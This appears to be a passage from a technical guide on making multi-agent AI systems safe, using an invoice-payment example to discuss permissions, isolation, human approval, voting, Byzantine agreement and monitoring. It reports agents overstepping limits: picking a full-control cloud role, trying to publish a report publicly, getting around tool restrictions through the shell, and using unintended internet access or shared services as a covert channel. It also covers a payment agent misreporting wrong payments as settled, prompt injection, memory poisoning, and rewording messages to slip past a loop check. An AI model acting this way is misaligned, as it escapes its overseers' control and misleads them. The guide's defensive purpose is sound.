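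Some actions are safe separately but dangerous together, so *Bounded Agents* (2026) includes forbidden combinations of actions in a scope. When one agent hands work to another, the receiving agent can take only the actions that both scopes permit, and it inherits the forbidden combinations from both. No agent further down the chain can remove one. The invoice company could forbid any chain of agents from both changing a supplier's account and paying into it unless a clerk confirms.

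Narrowing limits what a child can do, but the child can still learn restricted information. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) points out that a parent can look up restricted data itself and paste it into the child's instructions. Narrowing also would not have prevented the six wrong payments, because the recipient was a supplier on record with invoices due and only the account number was wrong.

### Separate the agents and check what passes between them

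Isolation means agents can affect one another only through channels the company has chosen. Each agent gets its own login, working folder and memory, and the harness blocks other connections. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design by Kravchenko and colleagues that reads untrusted data in a disposable branch of the agent's work, returns only a checked, structured result and discards the rest. The company could likewise start a fresh invoice reader for each document, so that instructions hidden in one cannot influence how the next is read.

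On the company's map, the payment agent holds the bank credential. In the design by Zhan and colleagues, agents hold no such credentials, so they cannot leak or misuse them. They send each request to a program on their machine, which checks the permission again before carrying out the action. *The Agent Operating System* also recommends short-lived permissions for dangerous actions, because a revocation may not reach a disconnected task immediately. At 50 payments an hour, a ten-minute permission would allow about eight more payments, while one that lasts all day could allow hundreds.

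Quotas and deadlines stop faulty work even when nobody has noticed the fault. *EdgeCitadel* (2026), a system for agents on several machines, allows at most five handoffs in a chain, 90 seconds for a reply and five unanswered requests at a time. It also checks for loops by comparing fingerprints of the first 200 characters of each message. An agent that rewords its opening sentence would get past this check, but the limit of five handoffs would still end the loop.

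A typed message has fixed fields, and software checks each field before delivery. In Ye and Tan's example, the input to a code reviewer must contain a repository name and a positive whole number. A payment request in the invoice team could contain the ledger's invoice number, the supplier's identifier, an amount and a currency. It should have no field for an account number, which the payment program can look up in the confirmed records, or for free text, where an attacker could hide instructions.

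For shared memory, the company can adopt the rule that would have rejected many of the invented claims in the 95 failed runs: no claim enters without a source. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that tracks the sources of files in a similar way. When an agent writes a file, the monitor records the sources of everything the agent read for it:

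L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ …,

where L is the set of sources. The monitor takes this from recorded actions, not from the agent's account of them. If it cannot establish the sources, it reports "unknown", and in the strictest setting the software then blocks the action.

Under this rule, the records agent could not have stored the account number at 09:00 without naming its source. But it could still have named a forged letter, so the company must also decide which sources are good enough for which claims. A letter might be enough to change a supplier's postal address, whereas a clerk should have to confirm a new bank account.

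### Match the safeguard to the action

How much protection an action needs depends largely on whether the company can undo it. Among the file misuse reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved data or secrets that the user could not fully recover.

| Class | Example in the invoice team | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible: the company can restore the earlier state | Drafting a payment schedule | Let the agent act, and record the change |
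| Compensable: a new action can offset the effect | Paying the right supplier twice | Delay, dry run and automatic checks |
| Irreversible: nothing reliably offsets the effect | Paying into a stranger's account | Human approval |

An action's class depends on its consequences. The company can easily restore an old account number, but payments may go to the new account before it does, so it should treat a change of account as irreversible.

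Delaying an irreversible action leaves time to cancel it, but this helps only if a person or program runs a check before the delay ends. The invoices in the example already waited more than 36 minutes before payment, but nothing checked the account during that time.

A dry run shows what an action would do before it takes effect. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. They tried it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review. For the invoice team, a dry run could list the day's transfers and compare their number and total with the ledger. This would expose a duplicate payment but not a payment to the wrong account, because the number and total would still match.

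### How well people approve actions

Human approval protects the company only if the person notices the bad request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers working with a coding agent each saw one clearly dangerous command among the permission prompts. Only 13.6% of them blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

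Anthropic develops this classifier, and the testers weren't risking their own projects, so the comparison probably favors the classifier. Still, users also approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary work, but they reject 39% of the agent's plans. People may think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, though a plan may also contain more to object to.

The information in an approval prompt also matters. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In their main example, which resembles the invoice team's work, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file. The request seems harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary.

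| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Action, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests.

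Asking people to write rules in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who wrote standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach than those asked to approve each action. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. Participants in this group then approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

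Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue, and recommend that approval prompts make clear whether an action can be undone.

### Let software enforce the clear cases

A company can send people fewer approval prompts by letting software decide the clear cases. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks whatever a deny rule covers, then lets through whatever an allow rule covers, and sends only the rest to a person.

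*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement step. In one example, a money transfer triggers a check that the recipient is a verified family member. If not, the software pauses the agent and asks the user. With hand-written rules, a robot agent carried out none of the hazardous test tasks, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Rules for agents that write code intercepted more than 90% of risky programs.

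The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show how well rules stop foreseen dangers. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the robot caught only 70.96% of the hazards.

Rules can also cover the order of actions. In an example from *Soteria* (2026), an agent may cancel a reservation only if it has already looked up the same reservation. A similar rule would suit the invoice team:

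for every Pay(supplier, account), there is an earlier Confirm(supplier, account).

Just before each transfer, the payment program compares the supplier's account with the one a clerk last confirmed, so the check also covers invoices already in the queue. If the accounts differ, the program holds the payment and the clerk calls the supplier. The clerk must take the telephone number from the original contract, because a forged letter would probably give the forger's number.

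If two suppliers change their accounts on an average day and each call takes five minutes, the calls take ten minutes of the clerk's day, and only payments to those suppliers wait. The supplier in the example sends an invoice every twelve minutes, so a five-minute hold would delay at most one payment. A call at 09:00 would have ended before the first invoice arrived at 09:12. Without the hold, a wrong account that nobody notices for an eight-hour day could misdirect 40 payments, at five an hour.

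Over 250 working days, the calls take about 42 hours. If staff need an hour to recover each misdirected payment, recovering from one error that goes unnoticed for eight hours would take about as long as a year of calls. With an alarm after two hours, as in the example, only six payments go wrong, and the calls would have to prevent seven such errors a year to save as much staff time as they take. But money sent to a forger may never be recovered, and a single large loss could exceed the cost of years of calls.

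By comparison, a clerk who had to approve every payment, at 50 an hour, would see 400 prompts a day and reach the fiftieth within the first hour. By their fiftieth prompt, Anthropic's testers were blocking only about one dangerous command in twenty.

### How limits fail

Limits often fail because people or agents set them too broadly. In an internal case Anthropic describes, its model Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full control of the cloud account. A classifier stopped it. People also grant broad permissions when narrow ones interrupt their work. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything the user can. Sandboxes, which confine programs to certain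 files and connections, create similar pressure to set broad limits because each new capability needs configuring, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes.

A permission list can also allow more than it appears to. *AuthorityLens* (2026) examined OpenCode, a coding agent whose child agents cannot delegate further. Some child agents are not allowed to edit files with the built-in tool, but all are allowed to run shell commands, which can usually change files too. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents could use the shell to get around restrictions on built-in tools.

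Isolation fails when agents share a service that nobody regarded as a channel between them. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had turned a shared package service into a message board. Outside connections can also go unnoticed. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 used an unintended internet connection to search for answers during a test. The map should therefore include every service that agents can reach, such as software stores, logs and caches, even those not meant for messaging.

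Limits can also push an agent towards a worse action if the task has no permitted way to give up. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. In Claude Code, the classifier returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so an agent cannot keep trying new routes indefinitely.

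The same could happen to an invoice that falls due today while the clerk cannot reach the supplier. If the acceptance test counted only paid invoices, the payment agent would have to pay into the doubtful account to pass it. The list of held invoices gives the agent an acceptable alternative. But an agent that can always hold an invoice may hold too many, so the accounts department should review the list every day.

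## Decide when a second agent's check is worth having

Limits cannot catch an agent that stays within its permissions and still gets something wrong, as the records agent did at 09:00. The company could have other agents check the work, but this takes more time and more model calls, and the extra agents may repeat the mistake. The main forms of redundancy miss different things:

| Form | Example in the invoice team | What it misses |
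|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A second agent rereads the supplier's letter and checks the record against it | Mistakes the reviewer would also make, and anything false in the letter |
| Vote | Three agents read the letter separately, and the harness takes the majority | Mistakes that most of them share |
| Debate | Three agents read one another's answers and argue until they agree | Mistakes that one agent defends well |
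| Outside check | A clerk telephones the supplier | Mistakes in the outside source |
| Standby copy | A second payment agent takes over when the first stops answering | Every wrong answer, because it reacts only to silence |

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose three agents check each change of account, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

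3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose that 5% of the letters are faint scans that all three agents misread. If each agent is still wrong 10% of the time overall, it must be wrong on 5.26% of the other letters. The majority's error rate becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.0526² × 0.9474 + 0.0526³) = 0.058,

or about 5.8%. A hundred agents would do little better, because they would all misread the same faint scans. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which something the voters have in common makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right.

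A common way to express the loss is the effective number of voters,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the example with faint scans ρ is 0.47, so the three agents are worth about 1.5 independent ones. At a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. The formula describes how much the share of votes varies by chance. It does not predict how often the majority is right, which also depends on how good the voters are.

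The company could also let any single agent hold a change of account, since a missed error is worse than a delay. The table compares this rule with a majority vote, assuming that the agents err equally often on wrong and correct changes.

| Rule | Errors | Wrong changes missed | Correct changes held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority must object | Independent | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one agent can object | Independent | 0.1% | 27.1% |
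| Majority must object | 5% shared | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Any one agent can object | 5% shared | 5.0% | 19.2% |

The stricter rule misses almost no wrong changes when errors are independent, but when errors are shared, it more than triples the false alarms and catches hardly any more wrong changes. Li and Hai (2026) studied this choice in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, using 174,384 votes by 28 models. Losses fell by about 13% compared with majority voting when the threshold reflected the harm from each kind of mistake but errors were still treated as independent. Also accounting for shared errors brought the total reduction to 15.7%, so most of the gain came from considering harm.

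### Different models make the same mistakes

The shared 5% was invented, but researchers have measured correlations of about the same size. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed.

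Newer models behave similarly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three developers, were right 92% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. On 300 pairs about safety, the three averaged 71%, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

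Low correlation alone is not enough either. In the same study, ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, but their majority vote was right on only 60% of the 400 pairs, partly because ties counted as wrong. A panel of six frontier judges and five of the small ones had the most accurate majority vote on the safety pairs (71.3%). On the other 400 pairs, the three frontier models did better by themselves.

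A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting was not a reliable way to identify it. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked attractive. On rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models, which makes 30 estimates worth about 1.65 independent ones.

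Mixing models from different developers gave almost no extra independence among the frontier judges in the study by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, where the correlation was 0.42 across developers and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family. Kim and colleagues, however, found somewhat more agreement between models from the same company. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, argues for giving each model family a single vote, so that a large family with shared mistakes cannot outvote the rest.

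Voting works better when there are many ways to be wrong. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that if wrong answers scatter while right ones coincide, the right answer can win even when most voters miss it. The invoice company should therefore ask each agent to copy the account number from the letter rather than ask whether the stored number looks correct. If two agents both wrongly answer "yes" to the yes-or-no question, their agreement looks like confirmation. If they misread different digits while copying, their answers will differ and the harness can hold the change.

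### Byzantine faults and the limits of agreement

A vote also assumes that the voters received the same information, but in a Byzantine failure they receive conflicting versions. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out when a group can rule out such confusion. One component sends a value to the others. All the correct receivers must settle on the same value, and if the sender is correct, it must be the value that the sender sent. If up to f components can be faulty in any way, including lying, a method that guarantees both conditions exists only if the total number of components n satisfies

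n ≥ 3f + 1.

Three components cannot tolerate one fault. Suppose the records agent sends the payment agent account number A, but the report writer tells the payment agent that it received B. Either the records agent sent two different numbers or the report writer is misreporting. The payment agent sees the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which happened.

With a fourth component, each of the three receivers can send the value it received to the other two and then take the majority of the three values it holds. If the sender is correct, at least two of those values are right. If the sender is the faulty one, the receivers all hold the same three values and reach the same result, using an agreed default if there is no majority. This takes nine messages. Tolerating two faults takes seven components and 156 messages.

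The guarantee also depends on the network. Every message must arrive unaltered, and the receiver must know who sent it. The receiver must also be able to tell when a message is missing, which requires a known maximum delay and synchronised clocks. If components sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, the limit of 3f + 1 no longer applies.

Even with this protocol, agents can agree on a wrong value. Lamport and colleagues note that when an input device supplies a meaningless value, their method ensures only that every processor uses the same meaningless value. If the invoice team's agents had followed the protocol perfectly, they would still have agreed on the wrong account number and paid into it. For important inputs, Lamport and colleagues recommend using several separate sources, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system.

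A company that runs all its agents on one trusted harness rarely needs the protocol, because the harness can send every agent the same message and count the votes itself. The protocol matters more when the agents belong to different owners who have no program they all trust.

Tolerating crashes takes less redundancy than tolerating wrong answers. If a component may stop responding but never gives a wrong answer, one standby copy covers one failure. Suppose each of two payment agents is down 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, but if half of each agent's downtime comes from a model provider they share, both are down about 0.5% of the time. A slow agent looks the same as a crashed one, so the standby may take over while the first agent is still running. The payment program should therefore accept requests from only one copy at a time.

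### Attempts with language-model agents

The classical results assume that correct components follow the protocol exactly. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models do. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to agree on one of their starting numbers between 0 and 50, and no agent had a reason to prefer any number. Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Merely mentioning that there might be malicious agents lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the researchers added agents that tried to disrupt the group, the runs mostly timed out, and agents rarely settled on a corrupted value.

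In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) added a classical filter to a similar game. Before each agent saw the others' proposals, ordinary code sorted them and removed the f lowest and f highest. Fifteen honest agents running on a small Llama model then agreed in nearly 100% of runs. In one set of ten trials with two malicious agents, agreement rose from 10% to 100%. The filter still worked when the researchers set f too high. But the malicious agents pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stayed inside the honest range could get past it. The method also needs values that have a meaningful order, so the invoice team could use it for estimates of next week's spending but not for account numbers.

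*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports correct answers from groups in which six of seven agents were faulty, while the classical bound allows only two. The system chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. It measures confidence either by asking the agents or by using a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. The groups answered every question correctly with the probe, but got only 20–40% of the safety questions right when the agents stated their own confidence.

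These results do not overturn the bound, which covers agents that lie about anything, including their confidence. The researchers used only ten questions per task and picked ones that strong models usually answer correctly and weak models do not. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises relying on stated confidence and has the receiving agent estimate it instead.

The experiments on agreement used small models and artificial games, and frontier models may follow a protocol more reliably. Until someone shows that they do, ordinary software should run the protocol and count the votes.

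### What reviewers and debates achieve

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which introduced the MAST taxonomy, also reports attempts to repair two systems, partly through better verification. One was ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company. The original design succeeded on 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). Better role instructions, including those for the verifier, raised this to 11 (34.4%), and a new structure that repeated the review until a senior agent approved the work raised it to 13 (40.6%). With so few tasks, chance could explain part of the gain, and the best version still failed on 19. In the other system, AG2, a design with a separate verifier significantly improved results on mathematics problems with GPT-4o but not with GPT-4.

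Reviewers often check what is easy to check. In one ChatDev run, a chess program passed review because its code compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. A poor reviewer can still be better than none. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes an automated search that redesigned a multi-agent system to reduce its count of MAST failures. The search removed the verification agent, which left no verification failures to count, and the system's performance fell.

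A reviewer also tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models, each grader overrated those less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same developer, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A reviewer can also be misled by a claim in the material it is given, as agents were in the experiments by Huang and colleagues by the comment that a bug had been corrected. The invoice team's reviewer should therefore read the supplier's letter without seeing the records agent's conclusion and write down its own, and a program should compare the two conclusions.

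Agents lose this separation when they debate. In the earlier example, three agents that vote independently are wrong 2.8% of the time. If they talk until they all adopt the most persuasive agent's answer, and persuasiveness is unrelated to being right, they are wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent. The company can collect a written answer from each agent before any discussion and send any disagreement that persists to a person. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) likewise recommends preserving disagreement, checking evidence and using human review where the risk is high. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes examining the agents' reasoning where it matters, because counting answers can hide a shared bias.

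### Another agent or another source

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) argues for redundancy. It quotes the MAST researchers' view that better models alone will not remove these failures, and it improves reliability by repeating the work and taking the consensus answer. This suits random errors, such as when one agent misreads a digit that two others read correctly. It may also be the only option when no outside source has the answer, such as whether a contract clause is risky.

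*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* draws the opposite conclusion from its failed vote, that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) moves verification out of the model and into ordinary code, which is cheap to run and free of the model's misconceptions but can check only what someone has expressed as a rule. Cost matters too, because simpler single agents with the same tools often match multi-agent systems for much less money, according to work cited in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.

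For the invoice team, the source of the evidence matters more than the number of agents. The company handles two changes of account a day, or 500 in a year of 250 working days. Suppose ten of these would go wrong without a check, six because the records agent misreads a letter and four because the letter is forged. Suppose also that each agent misses 10% of misreadings and cannot recognise a forgery, while the clerk who telephones the supplier misses 10% of errors of either kind.

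| Check | Misreadings missed per year | Forgeries missed per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent rereads the letter | 0.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Three agents vote, with 5% shared errors | 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| A clerk telephones the supplier | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| One agent rereads, and a clerk telephones | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Two extra agents prevent about one more error every four years. The telephone call prevents more than three errors a year beyond what the vote does. The clerk is no more careful than an agent, but the call works better because the forger does not control the supplier's telephone.

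### A rule for choosing

The company should first name the mistake it wants to catch and find evidence that the first agent neither wrote nor relied on. If a program can read that evidence, for example by comparing payments with the bank statement, the company should use the program. If only a person can get it, the company should save that person's time for actions the company cannot undo. If no such evidence exists, one reviewer should work from the original material. The company should consider adding voters only if they catch mistakes the reviewer misses in tests on past cases with known answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim also recommend using a small, trusted set of examples to find shared errors.

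An added check is worth its price if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × a × h.

Here p is the probability that the work is wrong after the existing checks, d is the share of those errors that the new check catches, and L is the loss from one error. The cost of running the check is c, the share of correct work that the check wrongly holds is a, and the cost of clearing one false alarm is h.

Suppose the clerk already telephones about every change, and the company considers adding the agent that rereads the letter. The agent would prevent about 0.54 errors a year, the unrounded difference between the last two rows of the table. It would also wrongly hold about 49 of the 490 correct changes. If each takes ten minutes to clear, that is about eight hours of work a year, so ignoring the price of the model calls, the agent saves time only if one error takes more than about 15 hours to put right. At an hour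 per misdirected payment, an error takes six hours if the alarm comes after two hours and 40 hours if the error goes unnoticed all day. The agent is worth having if wrong accounts tend to go unnoticed all day, but not if an alarm reliably comes within two hours and the company gets its money back.

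## Watch the running system and set the alarms

Whether a second reader of suppliers' letters was worth its cost depended on how soon an alarm would come. Alarms come from monitors, which can be programs, models or people. In the 1990s, multi-agent researchers were already proposing sentinel agents, which watched the other agents' messages and stepped in when something went wrong. A monitor can detect only what reaches it, so the company must first decide what to record.

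### What to record

| Record | Question it can answer for the invoice team |
|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Which account number did the records agent send, and to whom? |
| Tool calls and their results | Did the bank confirm the transfer, or did the request time out? |
| Reads and writes of shared state | Which invoices used the record that the agent stored at 09:00? |
| Permissions used and requests refused | Did an agent try to send more than $5,000? |
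| Versions of the model and its instructions | Did the mistakes begin after an update? |
| Cost and time | Is one invoice using ten times the usual number of model calls? |

Every entry also needs a time, the agent's name and the invoice number. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also record handoffs and the decisions of guardrails, which are checks that approve or block a request. The harness should write the log, and the agents should not be able to change it.

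In the runs that Zhang and Li's team recorded, the median log was about 108,000 tokens long and the longest about 638,000, so the team also made a short version with one line per step. Each line lists the step's name, status, duration, output size, number of identical calls and a few words of its output. One step shrank from 13,802 characters to 245. A company can keep the full log for investigators and give its monitors the short one.

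An agent's own report cannot replace the log. The payment agent counted the six wrong payments as settled in its own log. Agents also stop without reporting it. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) ran agents 30 times at a setting that makes their output more random. Eleven runs failed, and in seven of those the agent ended without an answer. A five-line program that checked whether the last step was empty or contained only a tool call caught all seven and raised no false alarms.

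An agent can break rules and still produce a correct result. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked 359 runs of retail customer-service agents against five rules, such as one that lets an agent cancel an order only while it is pending. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark had scored as successful, 21 broke at least one rule. In five of those 21 runs, the shop's software never rejected the action, so it was enforcing less than the written policy required.

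### Fixed rules, loops and stalls

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules to the log. A boundary rule raises an alarm when an agent tries something outside its permissions, such as writing to a store that it may only read. The harness blocks the action, but a person should still be told, because ten different attempts in a minute are less likely to be the result of confusion than a single attempt is. AIRLOCK, the containment system described earlier, also uses detectors at such boundaries.

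Other rules compare an agent's claims with the results its tools returned. Dubey wrote one program that recomputes the total an agent states and another that checks whether the agent made every tool call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failed runs and raised no false alarms in 63 correct runs. The check on totals caught 60% by itself. Because Dubey had written the programs after looking at those same failures, he then collected 120 new runs and tested the unchanged programs on them. They caught 93% of the failures and raised no false alarms in 64 correct runs.

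A third program checks whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and 46% of the runs in which Dubey corrupted the content the agent received. Its alarms almost always came within one step of the fault. These are excellent results, but they come from tasks with totals to recompute and a known list of required calls. Programs like these could confirm that the invoice team paid each invoice once and for the right amount. They would not catch the wrong account number, because the payment agent used exactly the number it received.

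A loop rule counts repeated calls. Zhang, Li and colleagues define a loop as at least three calls to the same tool with the same input. The rule should count only tool calls, because ordinary software repeats itself too. In one of their runs, for example, the framework checked its own event queue 1,591 times. When Dubey added a rule that cut off loops, looping runs ended after 10 steps instead of 30.

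An agent that rewords each attempt does not trigger a rule that detects identical calls, so the company also needs a rule that detects a lack of progress. In the example, invoices wait at most 48 minutes between the account lookup and the payment, so an alarm could sound for any invoice that is neither paid nor listed as held after 60 minutes.

### Learn what normal runs look like

Statistical anomaly detection learns from normal runs and flags whatever differs from them, so it can catch failures that nobody thought to write a rule for. *LumiMAS* learns from more than 2,000 normal runs of each application. One neural network receives each agent's running time, token count and number of tool calls, and another receives the text that the agents write, converted into numbers. Each network compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It learns to do this well for normal runs, so a poor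 reconstruction suggests that something is unusual. A third network combines the two.

Across seven test scenarios, the combined detector caught an average of 76.8% of faulty runs and wrongly flagged 26.7% of normal ones. Detection took 0.057 seconds, compared with 8.4 seconds for the fastest method that queried a language model. Results varied widely by scenario. When a web page contained hostile instructions that sent the agent in circles, the detector caught 94.2% of faulty runs and flagged 6.0% of normal ones. When the researchers poisoned the agents' memory, it flagged normal runs more often than faulty ones (65.4% versus 60.8%). Of the scenarios tested, memory poisoning is the most similar to a false supplier record.

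Dubey uses a lighter method that predicts the next step's data (its text, the model's uncertainty, the tool used, the time taken) and measures how surprising the real step is. A slow drift may never produce one very surprising step, so the monitor adds up small surprises:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ).

Here z_t is the surprise at step t compared with normal runs, κ is an allowance subtracted at every step, and an alarm sounds when S_t passes a threshold. If κ is 0.5 and the threshold is 3.5, one step with a surprise of 1.5 adds 1 to the sum, and four such steps in a row set off the alarm. The sum never falls below zero, so a long quiet period does not offset later surprises.

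The calculation takes less than a millisecond per step. Across nine sets of runs, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of loops, but at most 20% of the cases where an agent received the wrong document. It caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of correct runs on the same runs where Dubey's fixed programs caught 60% or 96% of failures without a false alarm.

The monitor also needs recalibrating for each deployment. Dubey calibrated it on agents running Qwen 2.5 and then moved it to agents that did the same tasks with Llama 3.1. It flagged 75% of the healthy Llama runs, and it scored a failed run higher than a healthy one only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recalibrating it on the Llama agents raised the 53% to 89%. A model update can therefore suddenly make a monitor unreliable, which is one reason to log versions. *LumiMAS* may likewise need retraining when a tool changes.

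Dubey's evidence needs some caution because he is the only author and he describes his 2,823 runs inconsistently. He says in one place that 770 of the runs used live agents with real tools, and in another that all of them did.

Some detectors look at the pattern of messages as well as the individual agents. They use a graph much like the company's map, except that it changes as the agents send messages. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou and Wang, 2025) trains a network to reconstruct this graph from a compressed version, and flags as suspicious the agents and messages that the network reconstructs badly. *G-Safeguard* (2025) tests a detector against attacks through prompts, tools and memory, with agents arranged in chains, trees, stars and at random. The detector also works without retraining on larger systems than the ones it was trained on.

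A graph method could detect if the report writer suddenly began sending messages straight to the payment agent. The wrong account number travelled along the usual arrows in the usual kind of message, so it would probably not stand out.

### Ask a model to judge the run

A language model that reads the log can detect changes of meaning, such as a summary that overstates what an agent checked. Zhang, Li and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentChaosBench, to test how well models do this. They took five applications with three to five agents each, such as one that writes database queries and one that assesses job candidates, and ran each on five inputs. They then repeated every run with each of ten faults injected, giving 25 normal runs and 250 faulty ones. Finally, they removed all traces of the injection from the logs and asked models to name the fault.

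The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% by chance. In the table, a fault counts as recognised if it was among the model's top three guesses.

| Fault | Recognised, out of 25 | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool returns an error | 24 | The error in the log |
| A handoff times out | 23 | The error in the log |
| A tool is 15 seconds slow | 11 | The tool's normal speed |
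| A task goes to the wrong agent | 10 | The intended recipient |
| A handoff is 15 seconds slow | 7 | The normal duration, which varies a lot |
| Somebody or something has altered a tool's output | 4 | The true content |
| A call goes to the wrong tool | 3 | The intended tool |
| An agent repeats a call | 2 | A count of identical calls |
| A guardrail lets a forbidden request through | 1 | The policy and the meaning of the request |
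| An oversized response floods the model's input | 0 | The normal size of the output |

The model did label 22 of the 25 normal runs as normal. Judging all 275 short logs cost $1.91, or about 0.7 cents each, so checking a day's 400 invoices would cost under $3 if their logs were similar. Judging the full logs cost $16.45 and gave no better results (21.6%).

Naming a fault is harder than raising an alarm, because a model that correctly suspects a run but names the wrong fault gets no credit. The table shows that a model adds little when the fault is a loop. DeepSeek listed the loop in only two of the 25 runs that had one, although every such run contained at least three identical calls, which a short program can count. The researchers have not yet tested such a program on the benchmark.

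A monitor can detect several other faults once it knows what is normal. In the study, giving the smaller model Qwen3-14B a normal run with the same input for comparison raised its recognition of oversized responses by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. A company rarely has a second run of the same invoice, but it can give the monitor the usual range of response sizes and tool run times.

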